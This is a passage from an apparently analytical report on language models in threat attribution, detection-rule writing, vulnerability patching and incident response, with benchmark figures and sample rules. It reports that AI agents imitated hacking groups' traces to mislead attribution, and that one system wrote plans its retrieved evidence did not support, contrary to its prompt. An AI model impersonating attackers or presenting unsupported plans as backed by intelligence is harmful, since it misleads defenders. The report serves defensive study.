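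Forging that header took some skill, but language models may make cruder imitation much easier. In experiments in *Synthetic APTs* (2026), AI agents given the profile of a known group left traces that matched the group's documented behaviour with a precision of 55% to 80%. The paper's subtitle overstates this as the "collapse" of attribution from TTPs. Between 20% and 45% of the traces did not match, and the figures from Saha and colleagues suggest that techniques seldom identified a group in the first place. Copying a published profile also doesn't give an agent the group's private code or servers. Still, analysts who rely on techniques alone now have more reason to worry about impostors.

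### One group, many names

Microsoft calls the group Sandworm "Seashell Blizzard", CrowdStrike calls it "Voodoo Bear" and Mandiant calls it "APT44". Security companies name groups based on what they see in their own customers' networks, and they often can't examine one another's evidence. Some names also include a word for a country. CrowdStrike uses "Bear" for Russia and "Panda" for China, and Microsoft uses "Blizzard" for Russia and "Typhoon" for China, so an analyst who uses one of these names also attributes the attack to a country.

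Some names for threat actors are true aliases, but others only overlap. *CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some sources use Lazarus as an umbrella term, while others track parts of it as separate groups, such as APT38. A program that treats the two names as equivalent may attribute everything Lazarus has done to APT38, while one that treats them as unrelated will miss reports that use the other name. Saha and colleagues merged any two entries that shared a name or alias, which is sensible for counting but risky for investigating a particular attack.

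CortexCTI links the names in different reports to shared records and keeps the exact passage behind each link so an agent can check it. Across nine CTI tasks, agents running on GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.832 with this system and 0.609 when they searched the raw files. Most of these tasks involve more than names, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from linking names.

In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that they would align their names for threat groups without adopting a common naming system. Their analysts compared evidence on individual groups and published a list of equivalent names, such as Microsoft's Volt Typhoon and CrowdStrike's Vanguard Panda. By the time of the announcement, they had reconciled the names of more than 80 groups, and they said that Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks would also contribute. The list makes it easier for people and models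 to look up an alias, but it covers only a fraction of the groups in Malpedia and is poorly suited to recording partial overlaps between groups.

### How researchers test models

The usual test removes the attacker's name from a published report and asks a model to supply it. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) does this with 50 reports, and *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) is its larger successor. *CyLens* instead tests a purpose-built system on reports about vulnerabilities.

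| Test | Material | Masking | Correct actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench (2024) | 50 reports from security vendors | Placeholders for actors and campaigns | GPT-4 52%, Llama 3 70B 52%, GPT-3.5 44%, Gemini 1.5 38% |
| AthenaBench (2025) | 100 reports that GPT-5 rewrote as bullet points | "They" for the actor; the sample item keeps the malware names | GPT-5 39%, GPT-4o 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31%; GPT-5 with web search 63% |
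| *CyLens* (2025) | Recently disclosed threats from vulnerability databases and software vendors | The worked example names the actor in the evidence | CyLens-8B 84%, o1 55%, GPT-4o 40% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the questions and the marking differ.

CTIBench also counted "plausible" answers, where the model named a related group and the report lacked the detail to settle the matter. With these included, GPT-4 reached 86%. In one case it answered APT35, an Iranian group, when the correct answer was MuddyWater, another Iranian group. In another, it attributed an attack by the Chinese group APT41 to APT29, a Russian group, because APT29 had been active since 2012. APT41 had also been active since then, so the date could not distinguish the two groups.

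AthenaBench has only 100 reports, and its scores depend heavily on which reports a model is tested on. GPT-5 scored 30% on the public half, which implies about 48% on the other half. Llama 3.1-8B scored 24%, but Llama-Primus-Merged, a version of it with extra training on security text, scored only 17%.

The way answers are marked can matter as much as the model. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through eight security benchmarks. They compared the models' rankings on two pairs of similar tasks from CTIBench and AthenaBench. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other. If there were no ties, about 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models swapped order. Berriche and colleagues mostly blame different rules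 for partial credit and aliases. For example, a marker who doesn't know that OilRig and Chrysene are the same group will mark a correct answer wrong if it uses the other name.

### What CyLens learned

CyLens's developers built it in three sizes from Llama models. They first trained these models on up to 271,570 threat reports, in order from old to new and from short to long. One language model had drafted these reports from entries in vulnerability databases, and another had revised them. The developers then trained CyLens on chains of questions, each building on the answer to the one before. To answer a question, CyLens works out what the user wants, extracts names and relationships from the report, retrieves documents from the web, reasons about them and writes a summary.

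Its 84% is the highest score in the table, but some of the questions barely concern attribution. In one, the model must name the actor behind Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j, and the expected answer is Mirai. Mirai is malware whose source code has been public since 2016, and many unrelated people have run it, so the name doesn't identify an actor in any of the four senses. OpenAI's o1 model answered "outside attacker", which was marked as a failure, though a cautious analyst might have given a similar answer.

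The worked example has a different problem. It describes traffic to addresses "known to be associated with APT28" and then asks which actor is likely responsible. Someone has already done the attribution, so the model only has to copy the name. The developers kept the test threats out of CyLens's training data, so it hadn't memorised those cases, but it may have learned which names usually go with which kinds of vulnerability and which kinds of answer the test requires.

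### Attribution from extracted techniques

Other studies turn a report into a list of techniques, then look for the group that matches the list. *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models* (Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer, 2025) does this with GPT-4 and embeddings, which represent text as numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings.

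An error in the list of techniques can change which actor is suspected. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 the raw evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed campaigns. The models found techniques that fixed rules had missed, but they also listed techniques that the evidence did not support. When removing victims' details from reports, they had trouble telling the attacker's infrastructure from the victim's, which confuses two corners of the Diamond Model.

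*Minerva* (2026) describes a training method that includes an attribution task based on ATT&CK's descriptions of how groups behave. The task replaces the names of actors, campaigns, malware and tools with general terms, which is stricter masking than AthenaBench's sample shows. But the descriptions have been public for years, so a model may still recognise a sentence about a group without the names.

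Meng and colleagues split attribution into seven smaller tasks, including choosing the actor from a list of candidates, spotting reused infrastructure and deciding whether a clue is a deliberate false flag. For the task on weighing evidence, they compare the model's explanation with a reference text using BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. An explanation could therefore score well because its wording is similar to the reference, even if it gives the most weight to the wrong clue.

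### Recall or reasoning

If a report was in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answer. CTIBench allows a rough check because some of its reports came out after the models' training ended. GPT-4 was correct on 58% of the earlier reports, which corresponds to 18 of 31, and on 42% of the later ones, or 8 of 19. Memorization would produce a drop like this, but with so few reports the drop could easily be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 did better on the later reports, with 42% correct against 35% on the earlier ones.

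The later score doesn't measure reasoning alone either, because a new report may mention malware that older reports had already tied to the same group, and a model can answer from that association. The AthenaBench sample lists three malware families, VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS, and several of the attackers' domains. A web search for the malware names has a good chance of turning up APT41. This probably explains part of the 24 points that GPT-5 gained from web search, although the researchers had paraphrased the reports to make the answers harder to look up.

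A better test would change the evidence, for example by replacing HeronLoader's encryption routine with one that belonged to Grey Lantern. A model that relied on the evidence should then change its answer, while one that had recognised the story would still answer Salt Harrier. Testers could also plant a forged clue, as the Olympic attackers did. They could include cases where the right answer is that nobody knows, whereas every AthenaBench question has a known actor as its answer.

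### The case for and against asking a model

The best argument for using a model is that it can have read far more reports than an analyst has time to read. The two catalogues that Saha and colleagues combined link to about 16,000 reports, which would take a full-time analyst eight years to read at an hour each. A model can suggest within a minute that an unusual loader resembles something from a 2019 report, and an analyst can then check the report. It can also do the tedious work of filling in a table with ten suspects, which helps avoid one of the most common mistakes in attribution, failing to consider the right suspect at all.

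For this use, the model's first answer doesn't have to be correct as long as the right group is somewhere on its list. Neither CTIBench nor AthenaBench measured how often it is. The lists may also favour famous groups. Almost any attack will share something with Lazarus, which has 92 techniques in its ATT&CK profile, while a quarter of the groups have seven or fewer. An analyst can partly correct for this by always adding an unnamed group and an impostor to the list, and by asking the model what evidence would rule out each suspect.

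Critics worry that a model's answer may be only a memorised link between a piece of malware and a name. Retrieval partly addresses this concern because it gives the analyst a source to check. Finding a sound published analysis of the same malware is useful, whatever it reveals about the model's reasoning. But retrieval would have helped little in February 2018, when a search would have returned well-informed articles about Olympic Destroyer's resemblance to Lazarus malware.

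False certainty may be the more serious problem. Models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy even when they only had to extract facts, and tests in which the correct answer is always a name give developers no reason to build a system that can decline to answer. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) describes such a system. It is a set of classifiers, not a language model, each of which recognises the malware of one group. If none of them finds enough evidence, the system gives no name. In one test, 87% of the samples came from groups absent from its training data, and it declined to name anyone for 94% of those. On samples from groups in its training data, 95% of the names it gave were correct.

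Even so, many of the names it produced in that test must have been wrong. Out of 1,000 samples, 870 would come from unknown groups, and the system would wrongly name someone for about 52 of them. If it answered for all of the other 130 and got 95% right, it would produce about 124 correct names:

124 / (130 + 52) ≈ 0.68

At best, then, about two thirds of the names the system gave would be right, and fewer if it also declined to answer for some of the groups it knew. A SOC can't tell in advance what share of its attackers are new, so it can't know how far to trust such a system.

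A SOC that does ask a model for a name can limit the harm from a wrong answer by recording which claim the evidence supports. An analyst needs only a few more seconds to write "Same cluster as the dental clinic; possibly Salt Harrier, because of the encryption routine" than to write "Salt Harrier". If the SOC later learns that the routine's source code had leaked, it can withdraw the name without discarding the cluster.

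## Writing detection rules and ranking vulnerabilities to patch

A hospital can prepare for HeronLoader without knowing who is behind it. Before an incident, hospitals use threat intelligence mostly in the form of detection rules, which specify what security software should look for, and a list of vulnerabilities in the order staff should patch them.

### From a sentence to a rule

Sigma is a format for rules that search logs. A rule's `logsource` block names the kind of log to search, and its `detection` block lists the values to look for and how to combine them (Davaslioglu and Kompella, *Sigma-Hunter*, 2026). Other software translates the rule into the query language of a particular log system, such as Splunk or Microsoft Sentinel, so many organisations can use the same published rule.

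Suppose a new report says that HeronLoader runs the PDF reader from the user's Downloads folder and adds it to a registry Run key. An analyst could turn that sentence into this rule:

```yaml
title: Program in Downloads folder set to start at login
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: registry_set
detection:
  selection:
    TargetObject|contains: '\CurrentVersion\Run\'
    Details|contains: '\Downloads\'
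  condition: selection
```

`TargetObject` is the registry entry that changed, and `Details` is the value written to it, here the location of the program. Both lines must match. The rule doesn't include the reader's file name, because attackers can quickly rename a file.

Without the `Details` line, the rule would raise an alert whenever a program set itself to start at login, as chat and update tools often do. If the analyst instead entered the reader's full path from the reception computer, the rule would miss the same attack on every other computer. A syntax checker would accept all three versions, and none of them would work in a hospital that doesn't record registry changes.

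A YARA rule lists strings of text or bytes to search for in files, and a condition for which of them must appear. For HeronLoader, the analyst might choose the strings "example.com" and "203.0.113.45", since the malware contacts both. A rule that requires both strings could find altered copies of the malware, which have new hashes. A rule that accepts either one would also flag harmless programs that contain "example.com". If the attackers encrypt the strings inside the file, neither rule would match.

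### Why resemblance proves little

Many researchers score a model's rule by how closely it resembles an expert's rule or the source report. Suppose a model reproduces the rule above but misspells the key as `\CurentVersion\Run\`. The rule would be almost identical to the original but would never raise an alert. Another model might write a rule that looks for the PDF reader connecting to port 7712, which could catch the attack despite sharing few words with the original. The original may also be out of date, in which case a perfect copy would be too.

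*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) relies on this kind of evidence for its system, AutoSigma. The system adds background from ATT&CK and vulnerability records to a report, finds similar public rules to use as templates, and has a second model criticise each draft. They tested it on five reports about APT41. With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, all 111 rules were valid when the critic was used, compared with 94 of 111 without it.

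Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, to measure how closely the rules matched the reports. AutoSigma scored 0.765, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 0.718. A rule can score well by repeating the report's vocabulary, even if it searches the wrong log. AutoSigma's rules covered 68 of the 76 techniques found in the reports and added 39 others. The researchers count these additions as a benefit, although models often list techniques that a report doesn't support. They left tests on live alerts to future work.

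Davaslioglu and Kompella trained a small Mistral model on public Sigma rules and tested it on 188 others. The judge, gpt-oss:20b, gave the trained model's rules 8.17 out of 10 overall and those of the same model without the training 4.61. It gave its own rules 7.88, the highest score among the models not trained on Sigma rules. The prompts included the field names, the logic and some of the values from the expert's rule, so the models had much less to work out than an analyst writing a rule from a report. Nobody ran the generated rules on logs.

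The study does show that a rule with valid syntax can still have poor detection logic. Gemma3:4b scored 7.64 for syntax but only 3.83 for detection logic. In one task, the rule had to detect the download tool curl.exe reading local files through addresses that begin with `file:///`. gpt-oss:20b wrote a rule with perfect syntax, but it looked only for `file:///`, so it would also match any other program using such an address.

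### Running the rules

A better test runs each rule on data from an attack and on harmless data. CTI-REALM, the Microsoft benchmark whose first step is finding relevant reports, does this for part of its score. The agent must then write a Sigma rule and a query in KQL, Microsoft's language for searching logs. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the queries on one to three days of logs that mixed staged attacks with ordinary activity, and calculated F1 from the entries the queries returned. They did not run the Sigma rules, but had GPT-5-Mini judge them.

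Of the 16 model configurations tested in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best. It earned 0.372 of the 0.65 points available for the finished rule and query, or 57%. Total scores across all the models averaged 0.585 on Linux tasks but 0.282 on cloud tasks, where an agent had to connect events from several logs.

When Chakraborty and colleagues also removed the tools for reading threat reports, the total scores of five models fell by 0.08 to 0.15. They conclude that the reports are essential, but much of the fall was automatic, because an agent without reports gets no points for finding them. The score for the finished detection fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 out of 1, with the smallest fall for Claude Opus 4.6. This fall was probably small because many task descriptions already state the behaviour to look for. An analyst who starts with only a report would have to work that out first.

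*RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) starts from recorded network traffic instead of reports and produces rules for Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic. The system first removes familiar background traffic, and a model then writes rules for what remains. Suricata loads each rule and runs it on the malware's traffic and on harmless traffic, and the system tries to repair any rule that fails.

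Across 1,296 recordings, checking and repairing syntax raised F1 only from 0.443 to 0.456. Running the rules on the malware's traffic raised it to 0.537. Running them on the harmless traffic hardly changed F1, but it cut the false positive rate from 0.128% to 0.006%.

The table compares systems on 200 of the recordings. The scores are averages over recordings, so F1 cannot be calculated from the other two scores. The last column gives the number of traffic connections that set off an alert, relative to the number that set off expert-written rules.

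| System | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Alerts relative to expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleAutoPilot | Claude Opus 5 | 0.618 | 0.830 | 0.656 | 1.49 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 0.536 | 0.967 | 0.623 | 10.99 |
| RuleAutoPilot | gpt-oss-120b | 0.523 | 0.610 | 0.524 | 1.17 |
| OpenClaw | gpt-oss-120b | 0.379 | 0.575 | 0.416 | 2.07 |
| Simple extractor | None | 0.130 | 0.809 | 0.195 | 8.18 |

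The simple extractor writes a rule for every domain, web address or similar item it finds. Its recall is high, but most of its alerts are useless, so the models help mainly by choosing what to write rules about. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found nearly everything but raised 11 times as many alerts as the expert rules. A few very noisy rules probably caused most of these alerts, since its average precision was still above 0.5.

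In tests by Ur Rehman and colleagues, the choice of model affected F1 more than the software around it did, at least with the strongest model, although they argue that the software matters more. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with Claude Opus 5 inside RuleAutoPilot raised F1 by 0.13, while replacing Claude Code with RuleAutoPilot raised it by only 0.03. The software did make a large difference to the number of alerts.

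This test also uses a reference, the public ET Open rules, but it compares the traffic the rules flag, not their wording. A rule that catches the malware through some other trace still counts as wrong. On other samples from the same malware family, RuleAutoPilot's rules had a recall of 0.57, close to the experts' 0.60, so they were not just fitted to one recording.

Even a small false positive rate can produce many false alerts. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) reports that its method detected 81.5% of attacks without any false positives on harmless traffic from internet-connected devices. An earlier system, RuleXploit, detected 72.7% with a false positive rate of 5.3%. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, that rate would produce 53,000 false alerts. The systems were tested on the same attacks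 they had used to write the rules, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the rules would detect new variants.

For email, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, hide one expert-written rule at a time from an agent and give it a malicious email that the rule caught. They then run the agent's own rule on a collection of labelled emails and calculate:

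score = ½ × (malicious emails flagged + malicious emails no other rule flagged) / all emails flagged

A rule that flags 50 emails, of which 40 are malicious and 10 of those are caught by no other rule, scores 0.5. The score favors rules that catch malicious emails the existing rules miss. But a rule that matches only a single malicious email scores a perfect 1 if no other rule catches it, so the researchers also measure how easily an attacker could evade each rule.

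### Rules in production

*GenTI* (2026) criticizes earlier work on generated rules for not being evaluated in production. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes a system at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that writes rules for detecting web requests that exploit known vulnerabilities. The system usually starts from a structured description with sample malicious requests, writes five candidate rules and revises each up to five times.

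A candidate rule must classify at least eight of ten invented requests correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, then estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or flag harmless requests. Next, the system runs most rules on a sample of up to five billion records of real web traffic. A rule passes if it matches between 10 and 500 internet addresses and other intelligence marks more than 70% of them as malicious. Security engineers review the remaining rules.

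In a comparison on 50 vulnerabilities, adding Claude's estimates and feeding its criticism back to the rule writer cut false positives by 67% without reducing the number of good rules. When the model was asked how confident it was in a rule it had just written, it always answered between 0.7 and 0.9, which was useless for telling good rules from bad. It judged rules better when told to look for specific flaws.

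The traffic test gives much stronger evidence than a comparison of wording, but it favours rules for attacks already under way. A good rule for a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited would match no malicious addresses and so fail the test.

### Severity, likelihood and known exploitation

Detection rules can give defenders more time, but the lasting fix for a vulnerability is usually a patch. No hospital can install every patch at once. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the number of new CVEs that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the 2025 figure. Three public measures, each of something different, help staff choose which patches to install first.

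The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The base score, the one usually used, reflects how easily an attacker could reach and exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do, but not how likely anyone is to try.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A statistical model, not a language model, calculates this probability from data about vulnerabilities and past attacks. An EPSS score of 12% is the estimated chance of exploitation anywhere in the world, not at a particular hospital.

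CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. A listing is strong evidence of danger, but CISA adds a flaw only after someone has noticed and confirmed an attack, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that it is safe.

Suppose a hospital has to rank four invented flaws:

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV | In the hospital |
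|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in a database server | 9.8 | 1% | No | One test machine with no network connection |
| B, in a file-transfer program | 8.1 | 70% | No | Not installed |
| C, in remote-access software | 7.2 | 30% | Yes | Installed, but with the vulnerable feature switched off |
| D, in a web application | 6.5 | 12% | No | Runs the public appointment system, which holds patient data |

The order is A, B, C, D by CVSS and B, C, D, A by EPSS. KEV puts C first and doesn't rank the rest. The hospital should probably patch D first, because attackers can reach it from the internet and would find patient data there. C comes next because someone might switch the feature back on, and A comes after that. B needs no patch. Abdullahi likewise argues that priorities should depend on exploitation, exposure and the importance of the affected system as well as severity.

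This order is reliable only if the hospital's records are accurate. If a department installed the file-transfer program without telling anyone, the flaw ranked last belongs near the top of the list.

### The National Vulnerability Database

Many security tools get their details about CVEs from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NIST staff add severity scores, the type of weakness and a standard list of affected products and versions to CVE records. Scanners use that list to check whether an organisation has the vulnerable software. In February 2024, NIST fell far behind with this work, leaving thousands of new records without these details. CISA began adding some of them through its own programme, Vulnrichment.

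In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database for AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Comments were due by 13 October (todb, 2026, *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*). One response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, calls for structural changes to the whole CVE system.

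CISA published its own framework for better CVE data in September (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). The US government also has Gold Eagle, an AI-based clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts quoted by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government was promising too much, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch. Until the records improve, software should not treat a blank severity field as a zero, because it may mean only that nobody has filled it in.

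### What language models add

Given a description of a flaw, a language model can suggest some of the missing data, such as the affected product, the type of weakness and the values that go into a CVSS score. It can't recover details the description leaves out, and a wrong version number could make a scanner overlook a vulnerable machine.

A small experiment at AWS shows how much the results can depend on the source description. Garg, Hager and colleagues gave their rule-writing system ten ordinary vulnerability descriptions, eight of them from the NVD, without the usual sample requests. It declined to write a rule for two. Engineers judged four of the eight rules it wrote suitable, some after small changes. They most often rejected a rule because no rule for web requests could have detected the flaw.

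AWS uses a weighted score, not the language model, to choose which vulnerabilities get a detection rule first. The score is based on keywords, KEV and security news. A listing in KEV raises it substantially, while flaws in isolated plugins lose points. This method is easy to audit, but Garg, Hager and colleagues don't compare the resulting order with EPSS.

*CyLens* has a language model estimate a vulnerability's severity and likelihood of exploitation, and evaluates the estimates against CVSS and EPSS scores. Agreement with EPSS can show that a model imitates it well, which might help when no score is available yet. But because a model that correctly disagreed with a poor EPSS estimate would score worse, this test can't show whether a model predicts attacks better than EPSS. CyLens also searches the web, so it might find the published score instead of estimating it.

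A fair comparison between EPSS and a language model would check both rankings against later attacks. Suppose attackers exploit 30 of 1,000 new vulnerabilities within a month, and a hospital has time to patch 100. If the 100 with the highest EPSS scores include 20 of the 30, recall is 0.67. If the language model's top 100 included 24, its recall would be 0.80 for the same amount of patching. The model would have to rank the vulnerabilities before the attacks began, without access to later reports.

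TIBlender's early warnings from social media came closer to such a test, but warning about a vulnerability before KEV lists it is easier than outperforming EPSS, because KEV contains no predictions.

A model may be more useful for the last column of the hospital's table. Vendors often explain in prose that a flaw matters only when a certain feature is on. An agent that can read the vendor's notice and the hospital's settings could check this for hundreds of flaws. A mistake could move flaw C to the bottom of the list while the feature is still running, so the agent should show staff the setting it found. Vendors' notices can also conflict or change, as they did for a Microsoft Exchange flaw covered in a later section.

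## Investigating and containing an incident

When an attack gets past the patches, a detection rule only raises an alert, and the security operations center (SOC) still has to find out what happened (investigating), decide what to do about it (recommending) and carry out the decision (acting). *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how SOCs already automate part of this work with playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps for a known kind of incident. A language-model agent works out the steps from the evidence, so it can handle incidents that have no playbook, but it can also make mistakes that following a playbook would avoid.

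### One compromised account

Suppose an alert at 02:14 reports that a hospital receptionist's account has signed in from an unfamiliar address, 198.51.100.23. An agent starts by checking the sign-in log, which shows that the same address tried one common password on 60 accounts and got into this one. It looks up the address in a threat intelligence database and finds that a laboratory reported it the day before for the same behaviour. Other logs show that the account then opened 1,200 patient files and connected to the appointment server. These are claims about the past, and an analyst can check each of them against the logs.

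The agent then recommends locking the account, ending its open sessions, saving the logs, and disconnecting the appointment server until someone has examined it. Whether this is good advice depends partly on facts the logs don't contain, such as whether the clinics can operate with paper records on a Monday morning.

If the agent has permission to act, it sends a command to the software that manages accounts. It should also check the result, because locking an account doesn't always end open sessions.

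The agent might confuse two receptionists with similar user names, or find the right account but recommend only a new password, which could leave the intruder logged in. Even if the plan is right, the command might fail. A high score for finding the account therefore doesn't show that the hospital would have got rid of the intruder.

### Following an attack through the logs

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), built mainly by Microsoft researchers, tests how well an AI agent can investigate cyberattacks by answering questions about them from logs. The team ran eight attacks, each modelled on a real one, against the cloud network of a fictional company, Alpine Ski House. The network's 57 log tables include sign-ins, emails, file activity and security alerts. The agent isn't given the tables' layout, so it has to explore them and write its own database queries, with at most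 25 steps per question.

To produce questions, the team drew a graph of each attack, linking every alert to the accounts, addresses and files involved. They then picked two alerts and had a language model write a question, with the first alert as background and an item linked to the second as the answer. A question might describe a suspicious sign-in and ask for the ID of an account that the attackers misused later. The agent has to trace the connection between the two alerts through shared accounts and addresses, much as an analyst would. The method produced 7,542 questions, of which the team used 589 for testing.

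A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0.4 if it contains the finding from the step just before the solution, and the finding before that adds 0.16. Because wrong answers can earn partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5's average of 0.606 means that it solved at most 61% of the questions, and probably fewer.

| Model (year of release) | All 589 questions | Email account takeover (57 questions) | Long intrusion run by hand (98 questions) |
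|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 0.606 | 0.825 | 0.491 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning (2025) | 0.582 | 0.779 | 0.506 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.487 | 0.632 | 0.481 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.456 | 0.632 | 0.443 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.293 | 0.491 | 0.273 |
| Phi-4-14B (2024) | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.082 |

The newest models tested came out in November 2025, and scores had roughly doubled in the previous 18 months, so current models may well do better. Scores also vary with reasoning effort. SC Media reports that GPT-5 scored 56.2% with high effort and 37.5% with low effort in Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft uses the benchmark to compare the quality and cost of models for its security products (Microsoft, 2025).

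The receptionist's case resembles the email account takeover, which also involved guessed passwords and took 17 minutes. The models did much worse on the intrusion that lasted about eight hours and set off 1,873 alerts.

Agents depended heavily on alerts that other software had already raised. GPT-4o, limited to 15 steps, scored 0.260 with all the logs, 0.213 without the alert tables and 0.459 with only the alert tables. Removing the alerts simulates a new kind of attack that no rule detects. The score with only the alerts is high partly because the team built the questions from alerts, but also because the other logs distracted the model.

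GPT-4o's score rose to 0.354 when its prompt included three worked examples, and to 0.563 when it could also try up to three times. The second gain would be hard to get in a security operations center, because the agent tried again only after the scoring system had marked its answer wrong, and analysts investigating a real incident have no such system.

GPT-4o also graded the answers. The team checked 163 of its decisions by hand and agreed with all of them, but the grading rules were lenient. If an agent named two accounts and one was right, the answer counted as correct, because security experts thought that narrowing the search to two was useful. An analyst can look at both accounts, but an agent with permission to act might lock both, including the one whose owner had done nothing wrong.

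Every question also assumes that an attack took place, whereas a SOC spends much of its time on alerts that turn out to be harmless. *SIR-Bench* (2026) is closer to that situation, with 794 test cases, based on 129 incident patterns, that start from the assumption that nothing happened. An agent has to find concrete evidence beyond the alert to overturn that assumption, so rewording the alert isn't enough. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on analysing incidents and sorting alerts, and concluded that their reasoning and reliability still needed to improve. *SecRespond* (2026) covers the response after a break-in.

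### Reading what malware did

An investigator also has to interpret technical records. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and CrowdStrike, tests models on this with multiple-choice questions. The first part has 609 questions about long records of what malicious programs did on an isolated Windows machine, such as which files they changed and which addresses they contacted. The second has 588 questions about 45 threat reports, which the model reads as page images.

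The models scored between 23% and 34% on malware questions and between 43% and 53% on questions about threat reports. These figures look worse than they are because a question can have up to ten options and several correct ones, and a model gets credit only for picking exactly the right set. A model that picks only three of four correct options scores zero, although an analyst might find its answer quite helpful. Random guessing would score 0.63% on the malware questions and 1.7% on the threat report questions.

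Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not gain as much on these questions as they do in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained them to reason about security, which was a reasonable guess in September 2025. The team finished testing before Claude 4 and GPT-5 were released, so the result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Llama models drafted the questions, which may have favoured Llama in the results, although experts checked every question.

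Models can miss evidence that appears only in an image. For one question, the report's only explanation of how the attackers got in was a screenshot of a tweet with malicious QR codes. All six models answered correctly from the page images, but only o3 did from the extracted text. When given both, three of the six answered incorrectly, perhaps because they relied on the text and ignored the picture.

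The benchmark does not test incident response. Deason and colleagues wanted to include it but left it for later because the right priorities depend on the organisation. For example, disconnecting an appointment server may be sensible in a small clinic but dangerous in a large hospital.

### Recommending a response with threat intelligence

*Advancing Autonomous Incident Response* (Tellache, Amara Korba and colleagues, August 2025) describes a system that uses threat intelligence to plan responses to alerts. The system looks up an alert's addresses, domains and hashes in VirusTotal. GPT-4o rewrites the alert to include the results, and the system uses the new version to search a collection of public reports on hacking groups. GPT-4o then writes a response plan from the alert and everything the searches found.

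The team ran the system on 100 real alerts from the French company Oodrive, where some of them work, and on ten alerts from attacks they staged. Three other language models graded the results from 1 to 5. On the real alerts, each grader's average score was between 4.26 and 4.97 for the relevance of the plan and between 4.19 and 4.53 for how well the retrieved material supported the plan. The relevance of the retrieved material scored lower, between 3.15 and 3.62.

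These scores don't fit together well. Tellache and colleagues explain that the searches often found nothing useful, partly because some alerts were false alarms, and that the system then wrote a coherent plan not based on what it had retrieved. This violated an instruction in its prompt not to answer in that situation. The graders should have given such plans low marks for support, but the averages stayed above 4. A SOC that received one of these plans could easily think that threat intelligence backed it.

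A security expert from the company graded the plans for the ten staged alerts and gave averages of 4.1 to 4.2. These scores are encouraging, but they are one colleague's opinion of ten cases, all known to involve an attack. Nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked.

### Planning with a small model

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, count how many actions a plan needs to complete a recovery. They describe the state of an incident by whether the team has done each of six things: contained the attack, worked out its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, fixed the vulnerability and restored the service. Recovery is complete when all six are done.

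They fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware, on 68,000 incidents with matching responses. To plan a response, the system repeats these steps:

1. It looks up indicators from the logs in an online threat intelligence service and adds the results to the model's input.
2. The model proposes three possible actions.
3. For each action, the model simulates the rest of the recovery three times and counts the steps.
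4. The system picks the action with the shortest average recovery and updates its estimate of the six answers.

The test used logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms. In one incident, the CryptoDefense ransomware had infected a server. The reference plan had six actions: disconnect the server and block the attackers' address, check the other machines, copy the disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade the operating system, and restore the data from a backup. The table gives recovery time as a number of actions, not hours, and an action with unnecessary steps counts as two.

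| System | Recovery time | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
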